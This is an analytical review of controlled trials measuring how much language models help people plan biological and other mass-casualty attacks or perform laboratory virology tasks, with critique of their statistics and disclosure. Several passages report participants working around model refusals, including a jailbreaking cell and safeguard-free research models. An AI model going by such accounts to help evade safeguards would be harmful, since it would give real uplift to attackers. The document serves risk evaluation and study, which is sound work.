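Both models in the RAND study had their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. One cell said that it "defaulted to using Google instead". When that happened, the trial was comparing two groups that both used the internet, and would have found little difference however capable the model was. LLM B answered more readily but in small pieces, and its users spent time getting past safeguards and checking facts. One cell thought the model might even have slowed them down.

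Refusals belong in a trial that measures what a commercial chatbot added for its users in the summer of 2023, because real users faced them too. But a trial with many refusals probably underestimates the uplift for an attacker who can get around the safeguards, or who has an open-weight model without any. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, although the MIT hackathon had already shown that someone could obtain one cheaply.

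Members of the jailbreaking cell knew how to get past refusals and still relied on published papers, which is some evidence that refusals were not the main obstacle. But this was only one cell, and it had access to only one of the two models.

The debriefs also show that users' impressions are weak evidence. The LLM B cell in scenario 1 said it had been getting the information it needed from the model, but then wrote the lowest-scoring plan of the original twelve. The hackathon participants' enthusiasm calls for the same caution.

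The experts graded only written plans. Nobody attempted the laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than the planning, so the study did not show how much a better plan would have helped an attacker. Walsh therefore thought RAND overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. He added that two plans with the same poor score can fail for different reasons, and that knowing why might help people decide what to guard against.

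### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published at the end of the same month, describes a trial with 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with a PhD and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

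Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological weapon. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn all the stages for any one weapon. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and they graded the answers without knowing who had used a model. Participants in the control group could be disqualified for using generative AI, and a proctor watched the experts' screens.

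OpenAI dealt with refusals by giving the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Because of the security risk, the students got the ordinary version. The average gains from having GPT-4, on 10-point scales, were:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Accuracy measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and completeness measured whether it gave the practical detail needed to carry them out. OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three metrics: how innovative the answers were, how long they took, and how difficult participants found the tasks. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and did not call any of the differences statistically significant.

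The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures don't establish that it helped experts more than students. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed that students spent time trying to work around the safeguards. The students' smaller gain could come from those refusals, from knowing less biology, or from chance. The students were also somewhat atypical, with a median age of 25 and more experience than OpenAI had expected.

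The gain in completeness may be partly an artefact of how people write, since language models produce long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The accuracy score has a different weakness, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

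### Was OpenAI's result significant?

Soon after the release, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had played down a worrying result by using the wrong statistical test.

OpenAI had compared the two arms separately for each metric, each task and each group of participants. If it did so for every combination, it ran 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so even a useless model has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the 50 tests were independent, the chance that a useless model would pass at least one of them would be:

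1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001, and the chance of at least one false alarm drops to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. But real effects have to meet the stricter threshold too. A gain with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant in a single test, but not in one of 50. With 25 people in each arm, only a very large effect could pass.

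Marcus agrees that the correction is appropriate for what he calls "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one stands out. But he argues that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would be significant if it were the only thing tested.

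The argument for the correction is that researchers who measure many things can decide afterwards which one mattered most. OpenAI listed five metrics and did not present total accuracy as the main one. Among the experts, accuracy was also the metric that changed most, so it would be easy to claim afterwards that it had been the main one all along.

Some of Marcus's own arguments show why statisticians worry about this. He notes that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. He suggests that experts may have been four times as likely to succeed with the model. But if the model makes no difference and five of the 50 experts succeed, at least four of the five will be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance. This was also one of ten comparisons, since there were five tasks and two groups of participants.

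He also points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But coin flips are independent, and these results are not, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

Marcus still seems to be right on the main point. The correction was appropriate for claims about individual tasks, but a single test of total accuracy comes much closer to showing whether GPT-4 helped overall. The strength of that test's evidence is less clear, because the footnote gives no p-value and readers can't tell how far the result was from the significance threshold. If the test was one-sided like OpenAI's others, meaning that it looked only for improvement, it was also easier to pass than the more usual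 two-sided kind.

Such a strict correction was an odd choice in any case, because OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a "tripwire" for dangerous models and wrote in the same report that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. Marcus guessed that the mistake was inadvertent. Walsh points out more generally that companies will seem to have a conflict of interest as long as they fund the studies of their own models, although outside researchers often can't get access to versions like the one OpenAI gave its experts.

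Whether the effect is statistically significant does not determine whether it is large enough to matter. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points under either test, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods were easier to find online than it had expected, and suspected that attackers are held back more by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information.

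### What the two trials can say about later models

The RAND and OpenAI trials are hard to combine because RAND graded plans that teams wrote over seven weeks, while OpenAI graded answers that individuals wrote in an afternoon. OpenAI thought its research-only model and larger sample might help explain why it saw a small gain where RAND saw none. Both trials used random assignment, a control arm with internet access, and expert graders. Developers later used much the same design in trials of attack planning.

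The results apply to models from 2023. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, without web browsing or other tools. RAND's two models date from the same summer. Many of the cells' complaints, such as those about refusals and the constant need to check facts, depended on how those models behaved. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants used models from 2025, did find a large gain over internet search.

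The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that repeating either trial now would find a large effect. But the RAND result couldn't rule out a large effect even for the next generation of models. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models they tested fell short of being able to plan an attack, and that the gap might have been small.

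## What have developers' later planning trials found?

The RAND and OpenAI trials used models from 2023 and found at most a small benefit to people planning a biological attack. Anthropic and Amazon have since run similar trials with newer models, and both report clear gains on some tasks.

Anthropic's early results resembled those of RAND and OpenAI. In 2024 it ran a trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 that found no significant uplift, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes Amazon's study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

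### Anthropic's trials with novices

Anthropic reported a large effect in 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a two-day bioweapon planning trial, some participants had Claude without its safeguards and the rest had only the internet. Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people for each group through two outside companies. The card calls them novices but doesn't describe their training. Participants with Claude could use its research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

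| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

The 38-point gain with Opus 4 is about four times the largest gain OpenAI measured with GPT-4, which was 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, or 8.8 on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough because the tasks and graders differed. Anthropic presents its result as an important update to RAND's finding of no significant effect and attributes the change to better models. Some of the difference may be due to refusals, which RAND's participants had to work around and Anthropic's did not.

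All participants, with or without Claude, made what the card calls critical failures. Those with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer, but every group had a success rate of zero if success means a plan with no critical failures. The ratio of 2.53 therefore compares the plans' scores, not the participants' chances of success.

The result is also imprecise. Anthropic doesn't explain what the figures after the ± signs represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.7. If they are standard errors, the interval includes 1.

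### Why no model could reach Anthropic's upper threshold

Anthropic interpreted the ratios using two thresholds from its own threat analysis. Uplift of at least 5 would create "significant additional risk", and uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and hands-on skill, but said it had used a similar threshold to be conservative.

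Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background. That was a sensible reading, given how wide the interval is. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, but did not do the same for Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70.

The upper threshold also runs into the limit that the control score sets on any ratio. Ho and Berg noticed that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. If 100% is the best possible score, then:

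highest possible ratio = 1 ÷ control score = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

That makes 5 unreachable, although Ho and Berg acknowledge that the threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%. The card doesn't give the scale's range.

The card also offers an alternative to the fivefold threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial could not have detected significant additional risk under either threshold, because the largest possible gain over the 25% scored without the model was 75 points. If it means that people with the model score at least 80%, the trial could have detected such risk at a ratio of only 3.2.

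Since the ceiling falls as the control score rises, ratios from trials with different control groups are hard to compare. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the possible improvement people achieved:

share of available gain = (score with model − control score) ÷ (100% − control score)

On this measure, participants with Opus 4 achieved 51% of the available gain, and those with Sonnet 4 achieved 23%.

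### Anthropic's trials with experts

By November 2025, Anthropic's list of tests for novice uplift no longer included a human trial. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 instead describes a trial in which Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the grading rubric. The trial addresses a separate worry, that a model could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

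The card compares the result with earlier trials of the same task. In the table below, the control scores and the two columns to the right of the ratio are calculated from Anthropic's figures, assuming that 100% is a perfect score.

| Model | Score with model | Control score | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Share of available gain | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 3.3 | 14% | 9.57 |
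| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 3.7 | 31% | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 2.9 | 50% | 5.8 |

The ratio hardly changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the share of the available gain rose from 31% to 50%. The ratio understates the improvement because the control group did better in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributes this to time, since everyone had four days in that trial and only two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra days may also have helped the people using Opus 4.5, so comparing the shares doesn't isolate the difference between the models either.

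Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance, a ratio above 2 and fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model. Meeting either would be an "important signal of increasing model capabilities". Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, which missed the threshold by about one percentage point in its average score. Trials of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so little should depend on the difference. Anthropic, which did not treat the thresholds as a limit on acceptable risk, called them highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable and because a good written protocol may poorly predict what happens in a laboratory.

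If one failure is enough to ruin a protocol, the number of failures is more informative than the average score. As an illustration, if all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about one protocol in 76,000 would avoid them all when the average is 8.36 failures, compared with about one in 1,100 when the average is 5.8. Real errors are not independent, since a step that defeats one expert will often defeat the others. But the chance of an error-free protocol could still rise many times over while the ratio of average scores goes from 1.82 to 1.97.

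Anthropic kept running these trials in 2026. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports another virology protocol trial and one in what Anthropic calls creative biology. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a virology trial and one about a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. If the rubric still had 18 possible failures, 4.3 would be low enough to meet the threshold Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, although any one of those failures would probably make a protocol fail.

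*Section 2* gives average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". If experts using the model achieved the higher score, they scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, but the label could also mean that the model did the task alone. Comparisons between trials also need caution. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people with Opus 4.5 had made a few months earlier, and it seems more likely that the participants or conditions differed than that the newer model was worse at biology.

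Anthropic's assessments now focus mainly on experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The company's open question is therefore whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but that it is uncertain how much the model would accelerate experts. Controlled trials with experts could reduce that uncertainty, and MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments.

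### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published a much larger study. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527, each of whom planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. (The group sizes they report add up to 531.) For the first three kinds of attack, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. For the nuclear task, they needed no background and could have taken at most two relevant courses.

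Gupta and colleagues left complete beginners out of the other three tasks because they thought beginners could not turn a model's advice into action. That may be right, but an uplift trial could test it. The study can't show whether a model would help a person with no training in the field.

Participants received a fictional attacker's biography, a fixed goal and a limited budget. They had six hours to write a plan. Each of the four tasks had three groups of roughly 45 people:

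- One group planned with internet search, then came back on another day and spent four hours revising their plans with a model.
- A control group planned with internet search and did not return.
- The last group planned with the model from the start.

The researchers don't name the model, which was unreleased, and participants knew it only by an alias. In an appendix, the researchers call the study a randomized trial, but when they explain how they assigned participants, they mention only that they tried to balance the groups by experience with language models.

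The paper also doesn't state whether people with the model could search the web, only that the group without the model had internet search "instead". If people with the model couldn't search, the study compared a model with a search engine, and it probably understates what someone would gain by having both.

### Making a plan and revising one

The three groups allow two comparisons. Generative uplift is how much better people plan when they have the model from the start, compared with everyone who planned without it. Revisionist uplift is how much people improve their own plans by revising them with the model. Both matter for misuse because an attacker may ask a model where to begin or bring it a plan to improve.

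The revision comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement on the second day could have come from the model, from four more hours of work, or from looking at the plan afresh. The design would need another group that revised with internet search alone.

A panel of 67 experts graded the plans, with at least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security assessing each one. Gupta and colleagues added more graders when scores were far apart. Staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" to keep the graders from knowing who had used the model. The graders scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and estimated how likely each stage and the whole plan were to succeed.

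Gupta and colleagues set three conditions for what they call material uplift:

1. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
2. It must be at least 10% of the range of the scale, for example 10 percentage points on an estimate of the chance of success.
3. Both generative and revisionist uplift must pass these tests.

If at least one measure meets all three conditions, the model has provided material uplift for that kind of weapon. The size requirement improves on the earlier trials, because a difference can be statistically significant in a very large study but too small to matter. However, the 10% figure is a convention, and the paper does not connect it to any amount of harm.

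Requiring both kinds of uplift to pass is harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues argue that this gives confidence that a gain is more than noise, but they also write that the two kinds capture "fundamentally different phenomena". A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but did not help them improve existing ones would fail the test, although an attacker would need only one kind of help. The rule also makes real effects easier to miss. If the study had an independent 80% chance of detecting each kind of uplift, it would detect both only 64% of the time.

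### Expert-level plans without material uplift

The graders also rated the quality of the scientific instruction in the plans people made with the model. A plan counted as expert-level if it matched what an experienced teacher with a relevant PhD would provide.

| Kind of weapon | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
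| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological tasks had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in only one of them. Based on the ratings alone, the model would have seemed equally worrying in both. They measure absolute capability, because the graders used this scale only for plans made with the model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is a baseline capability of the model, which does not separate the dangerous cases from the others.

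The model may have made some difference even where the result was "no material uplift". In the chemical task, people who revised their plans with the model improved the operational side, such as security and logistics, but not the scientific, technical side. The paper's written results don't give the control groups' scores, so readers can't tell whether the chemical planners already did well with a search engine or whether the model helped them by an amount that the strict rule did not detect.

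Biology showed the least sign of uplift in Amazon's trial, which is surprising given Anthropic's results. Anthropic's gain of 38 points out of 100 was nearly four times the minimum Amazon required. Amazon's participants had six hours, while Anthropic's had up to two days, and the two trials used different models and tasks. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither result should be taken as the effect of language models in general on biological planning.

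### Does the radiological result pass Amazon's own test?

Gupta and colleagues mark the radiological task as meeting their rule for material uplift, but their written account doesn't establish this. The only radiological gain they describe is in the technical quality of plans that people made with the model from the start. In their closing recommendations, they likewise ask why the model provided generative uplift. They don't name any measure on which revision also produced a large enough gain, which their rule requires.

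One set of figures suggests that revising a plan with the model helped less than using it from the start. Technical experts gave radiological plans made with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that people had revised with it. The comparison is inconclusive without knowing how the revised plans scored before revision. Gupta and colleagues also report that in at least one of the four tasks, the two kinds of uplift were statistically significant and went in opposite directions, but they don't say which task.

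The safest reading is that the model helped people write better radiological plans, but that material uplift under the paper's definition is unconfirmed. The improvement in the plans is arguably what matters for assessing risk, because the joint requirement was too strict.

The experts did not think most of the plans would work. Gupta and colleagues averaged the estimates of the technical and operational experts separately and used the lower figure. For plans made or revised with the model, this put the chance of delivering the weapon at 7% in the biological task, 11% in the chemical and 23% in the radiological. They compared these figures with the share of past plots in which attackers used a weapon, which was 55% for chemical plots and 7% for radiological ones. The radiological share rests on three cases out of 42, so one or two more attacks would have changed it considerably. Gupta and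 colleagues point out that the experts' estimates are guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and adding content filters. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test, but gives no figures for that test.

### What developers disclose

In all these trials, the company that wanted to release the model also chose the test and decided what to publish. Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or understate the risk, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. Companies don't appear to have simply concealed bad results, since Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4 in response to a result it could have dismissed under its own threshold, and Amazon published a finding against its own model. But outsiders can't know which trials companies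 ran and did not report.

The unpublished rubrics are a bigger obstacle. A score of 63% means little without knowing what earns points, because a rubric could give most of its points for background knowledge that a model supplies easily, or for the few steps that stop people. Developers have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed rubric for a bioweapon plan is close to a set of instructions. But they can still disclose some of their method. Amazon published its measures, the wording of its guidance to graders and its decision rule, while keeping the plans private.

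Safety doesn't explain all the gaps. Ho and Berg observe that companies leave out details that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores or the effort that testers put into elicitation. The description of the Opus 4.5 trial omits the number of experts who took part. Amazon doesn't name the model it tested, so readers can't compare the result with that model's scores on other tests. None of these trials clearly provides all the information needed to complete the template sentence in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

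STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is an attempt to fix this. It sets out how developers should report chemical and biological evaluations in documents such as system cards, so that outsiders can judge them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the work on STREAM found that no model report met its criteria. Their own paper has reporting problems too. For example, it states that OpenAI's evaluations had no control groups or randomization, but its appendix correctly lists OpenAI's GPT-4 study as a randomized controlled trial.

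Other developers have published less about human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list evidently did not cover every past trial, since it left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study and an uplift trial for Meta's Llama 3 that Ho and Berg mention.

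Companies also differ in how much they report about biological tests in general. When Ho and Berg compared system cards in June 2025, Anthropic described ten types of biological evaluation for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, in less detail than for some earlier models. Google reported even less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did Meta for Llama 4. Ho and Berg found no public information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run such tests.

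More recent documents leave similar gaps. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives detailed benchmark scores, but these don't measure uplift. In the post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests but withheld the results, and added that Anthropic sometimes does this too.

A company that publishes no trial may have a model that gives as much uplift as Claude. Ho and Berg point out that nobody knows how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's bioweapon planning trial, although they considered it about as capable as Opus 4. They would put more trust in tests by outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or RAND, which can compare several companies' models. But these bodies often couldn't test the newest models before release, and some of their reports did not name the models tested.

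## Does help with biology carry over to work in the laboratory?

In the planning trials by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, experts graded documents and nobody had to carry out a plan. A person with good instructions can still contaminate a sample, order the wrong material or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Researchers have to put people in a laboratory and check what they make to find out whether a model's help is enough to overcome these problems.

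Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the main tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 28% on virology questions with much the same generation of models and 5% without models.

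### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological science. The trial's "novices" were therefore new to laboratory work but may already have known a fair amount of biology.

All participants first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so refusals probably lowered the measured uplift less than they did in RAND's study.

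The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were pipetting tiny volumes of liquid accurately and measuring how much RNA a sample contained.

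Staff told participants only what they had to achieve. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Active Site also tried to keep the control group from secretly using AI. Participants worked on supplied laptops and phones that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

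### Few people finished in either group

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few participants succeeded that two more successes among those with models would have reversed the direction of the result, raising the ratio to 1.18.

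Before the trial, Hong and colleagues ran pilot simulations to estimate how many people would succeed. The table compares those estimates with the task results reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
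| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers were nearly right about how people would do at cell culture without a model, but cloning and virus production were far harder than they expected. They had expected models to help most with cloning, but it was the only one of the five tasks on which people with models did worse than people without them. On the two tasks outside the core sequence, people with models did slightly better, at 82% compared with 78% for pipetting and 10% compared with 7% for measuring RNA.

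Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who worked on it while at the AI evaluation organization METR, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. Nine people with almost no laboratory experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks. That result is relevant to estimating how many people could do such work, but it does not measure uplift, because five of the nine had no model.

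### What a trial of this size could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, which requires about 75 people in each group if 18.8% of people finish without models and 40.4% finish with them.

At the completion rates seen in the trial, the same number of people gave much less statistical power. The calculated power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed a near-doubling of the completion rate. For an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, the power was 73%.

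A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

n ≈ (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of a depends on how strict the significance test is, and b on how much power the researchers want. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is the kind Active Site used, a is 1.645. For a power of 80%, b is 0.842. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need:

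n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 250

A two-sided test raises a to 1.96 and the number of people needed in each group to about 320. Active Site had 76 and 77 people in its two groups. The required numbers are so high mainly because success rates are low. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% would take only about 62 people in each group, because the gap between the two rates is three times as wide.

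The trial excludes some large effects. A fivefold increase in completion, the size that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern, is well outside the interval, and so is a tripling. But the interval includes both a doubling and a halving, and nine successes are too few to prove that models are useless in the laboratory.

The result contradicts what experts expected if uplift is measured as a difference, but not if it is measured as a ratio. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. A rough 95% interval for the difference the trial observed runs from −9 to +6 points, so the forecast gain was clearly too high. But a ratio of 2.25 is still compatible with the data. The forecasters overestimated how many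 novices would finish in both groups, but they may have been right about how much a model multiplies the chance of success.

In a post for METR (2026) on the lessons of the trial, Righetti writes that the result still led several experts to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and had seen each other's estimates. Even someone who still believes the ratio is 2 could reasonably lower their estimate, because doubling a small number of successful novices adds fewer people than doubling a large one.

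### Did models help people get further?

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The risk ratio was 1.25, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, with a p-value of 0.025. Participants with models also reached the goal about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

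The lower p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a one-sided test, and because both groups contained 64 regular attenders, a two-sided test would give exactly double the figure, or 0.05. The researchers also tested cell culture and three other tasks separately, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect may well be real, but strong evidence would require repeating the study.

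Hong and colleagues then broke the last four tasks down into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps and a lead at 16.) These leads are not independent evidence, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. An analysis of the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped.

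To estimate the overall effect, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model moves each task's estimate part of the way towards the average for the others, which makes the estimates for tasks with few successes less erratic. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

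For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses results from the individual tasks, and people with models did better on most of those. If 1.32 is right and 6.6% of people finish without a model, about 8.7% would finish with one, or about two more people in every hundred.

The researchers chose to pool the tasks this way after seeing how few people finished, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance. Other versions of the analysis gave broadly similar figures, so the estimate doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of assumptions. Together with the cell-culture result, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. How much a modest benefit matters also depends on time, because people who got further in eight weeks might have finished in six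 months, or might have stayed stuck at the next obstacle.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The effect may have been small because participants knew what to do but lacked the manual skill, or because the models gave them bad advice. In 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to tell the two apart. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings for the cloning task.

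Before starting the practical work on that task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a collection and a method for joining them. This part needs no manual skill, and a model with enough information should be good at it. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 participants with models requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so it looked as though nearly everyone knew what to do but most of them failed at the practical work.

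Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed what people had actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a correct combination of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
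| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) suggested by the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift.

The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who find the right design are probably more careful or more capable than those who don't, and the others might have failed at the bench even with a workable design. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, roughly 1.75 times the 18% in the internet group. Better advice could therefore have turned a slight disadvantage on this task into a sizeable gain, but even on this generous assumption most people would still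 have failed.

These figures come only from the group with models, so they don't show how much the bad advice hurt people's work compared with using a search engine. Hong and colleagues found that this group and the internet group requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison used the lenient count, which was later corrected using the notebooks. A fair test would apply the stricter count to both groups.

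Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants may also not have made full use of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment is failing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

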